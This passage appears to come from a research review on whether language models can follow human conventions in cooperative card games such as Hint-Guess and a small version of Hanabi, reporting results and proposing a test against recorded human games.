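Language models do better when ordinary reasoning leads to the convention. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Suppose the partner holds a 1 and a 2, and the player holds a 1 and a 3. The player can show the 3 to indicate the partner's 2, because showing the 1 would indicate the partner's 1.

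Hayler and colleagues tested four recent models in four kinds of situation. In three of these, the models always gave the hint that people would expect, and in the hardest they did so 94% of the time. As a group, the models matched the success rate of human players in an earlier study, though all of the models' partners were also models.

In a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, the models scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that a self-play method reaches. In a common failure, the player receiving a hint wrongly assumed that its partner had followed the Good Touch Principle, a Hanabi convention that players hint only at cards the team will eventually play. Models can evidently learn a human convention from text and still misjudge whether their partner is using it. The written principle did not improve these scores.

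An easy test of the anchor idea would be to have a current language model predict moves in recorded human games. Dizdarević and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of the prediction part of their challenge. In that part, the clone trained on the challenge's small set of released games has a loss of 0.86 per move. A language model that matched this after reading only the H-Group's manual could replace at least that set of records as an anchor. It would still take a trial with people to find out whether the model would also make a good partner, and no trial seems to have paired people with a language model in Hanabi.
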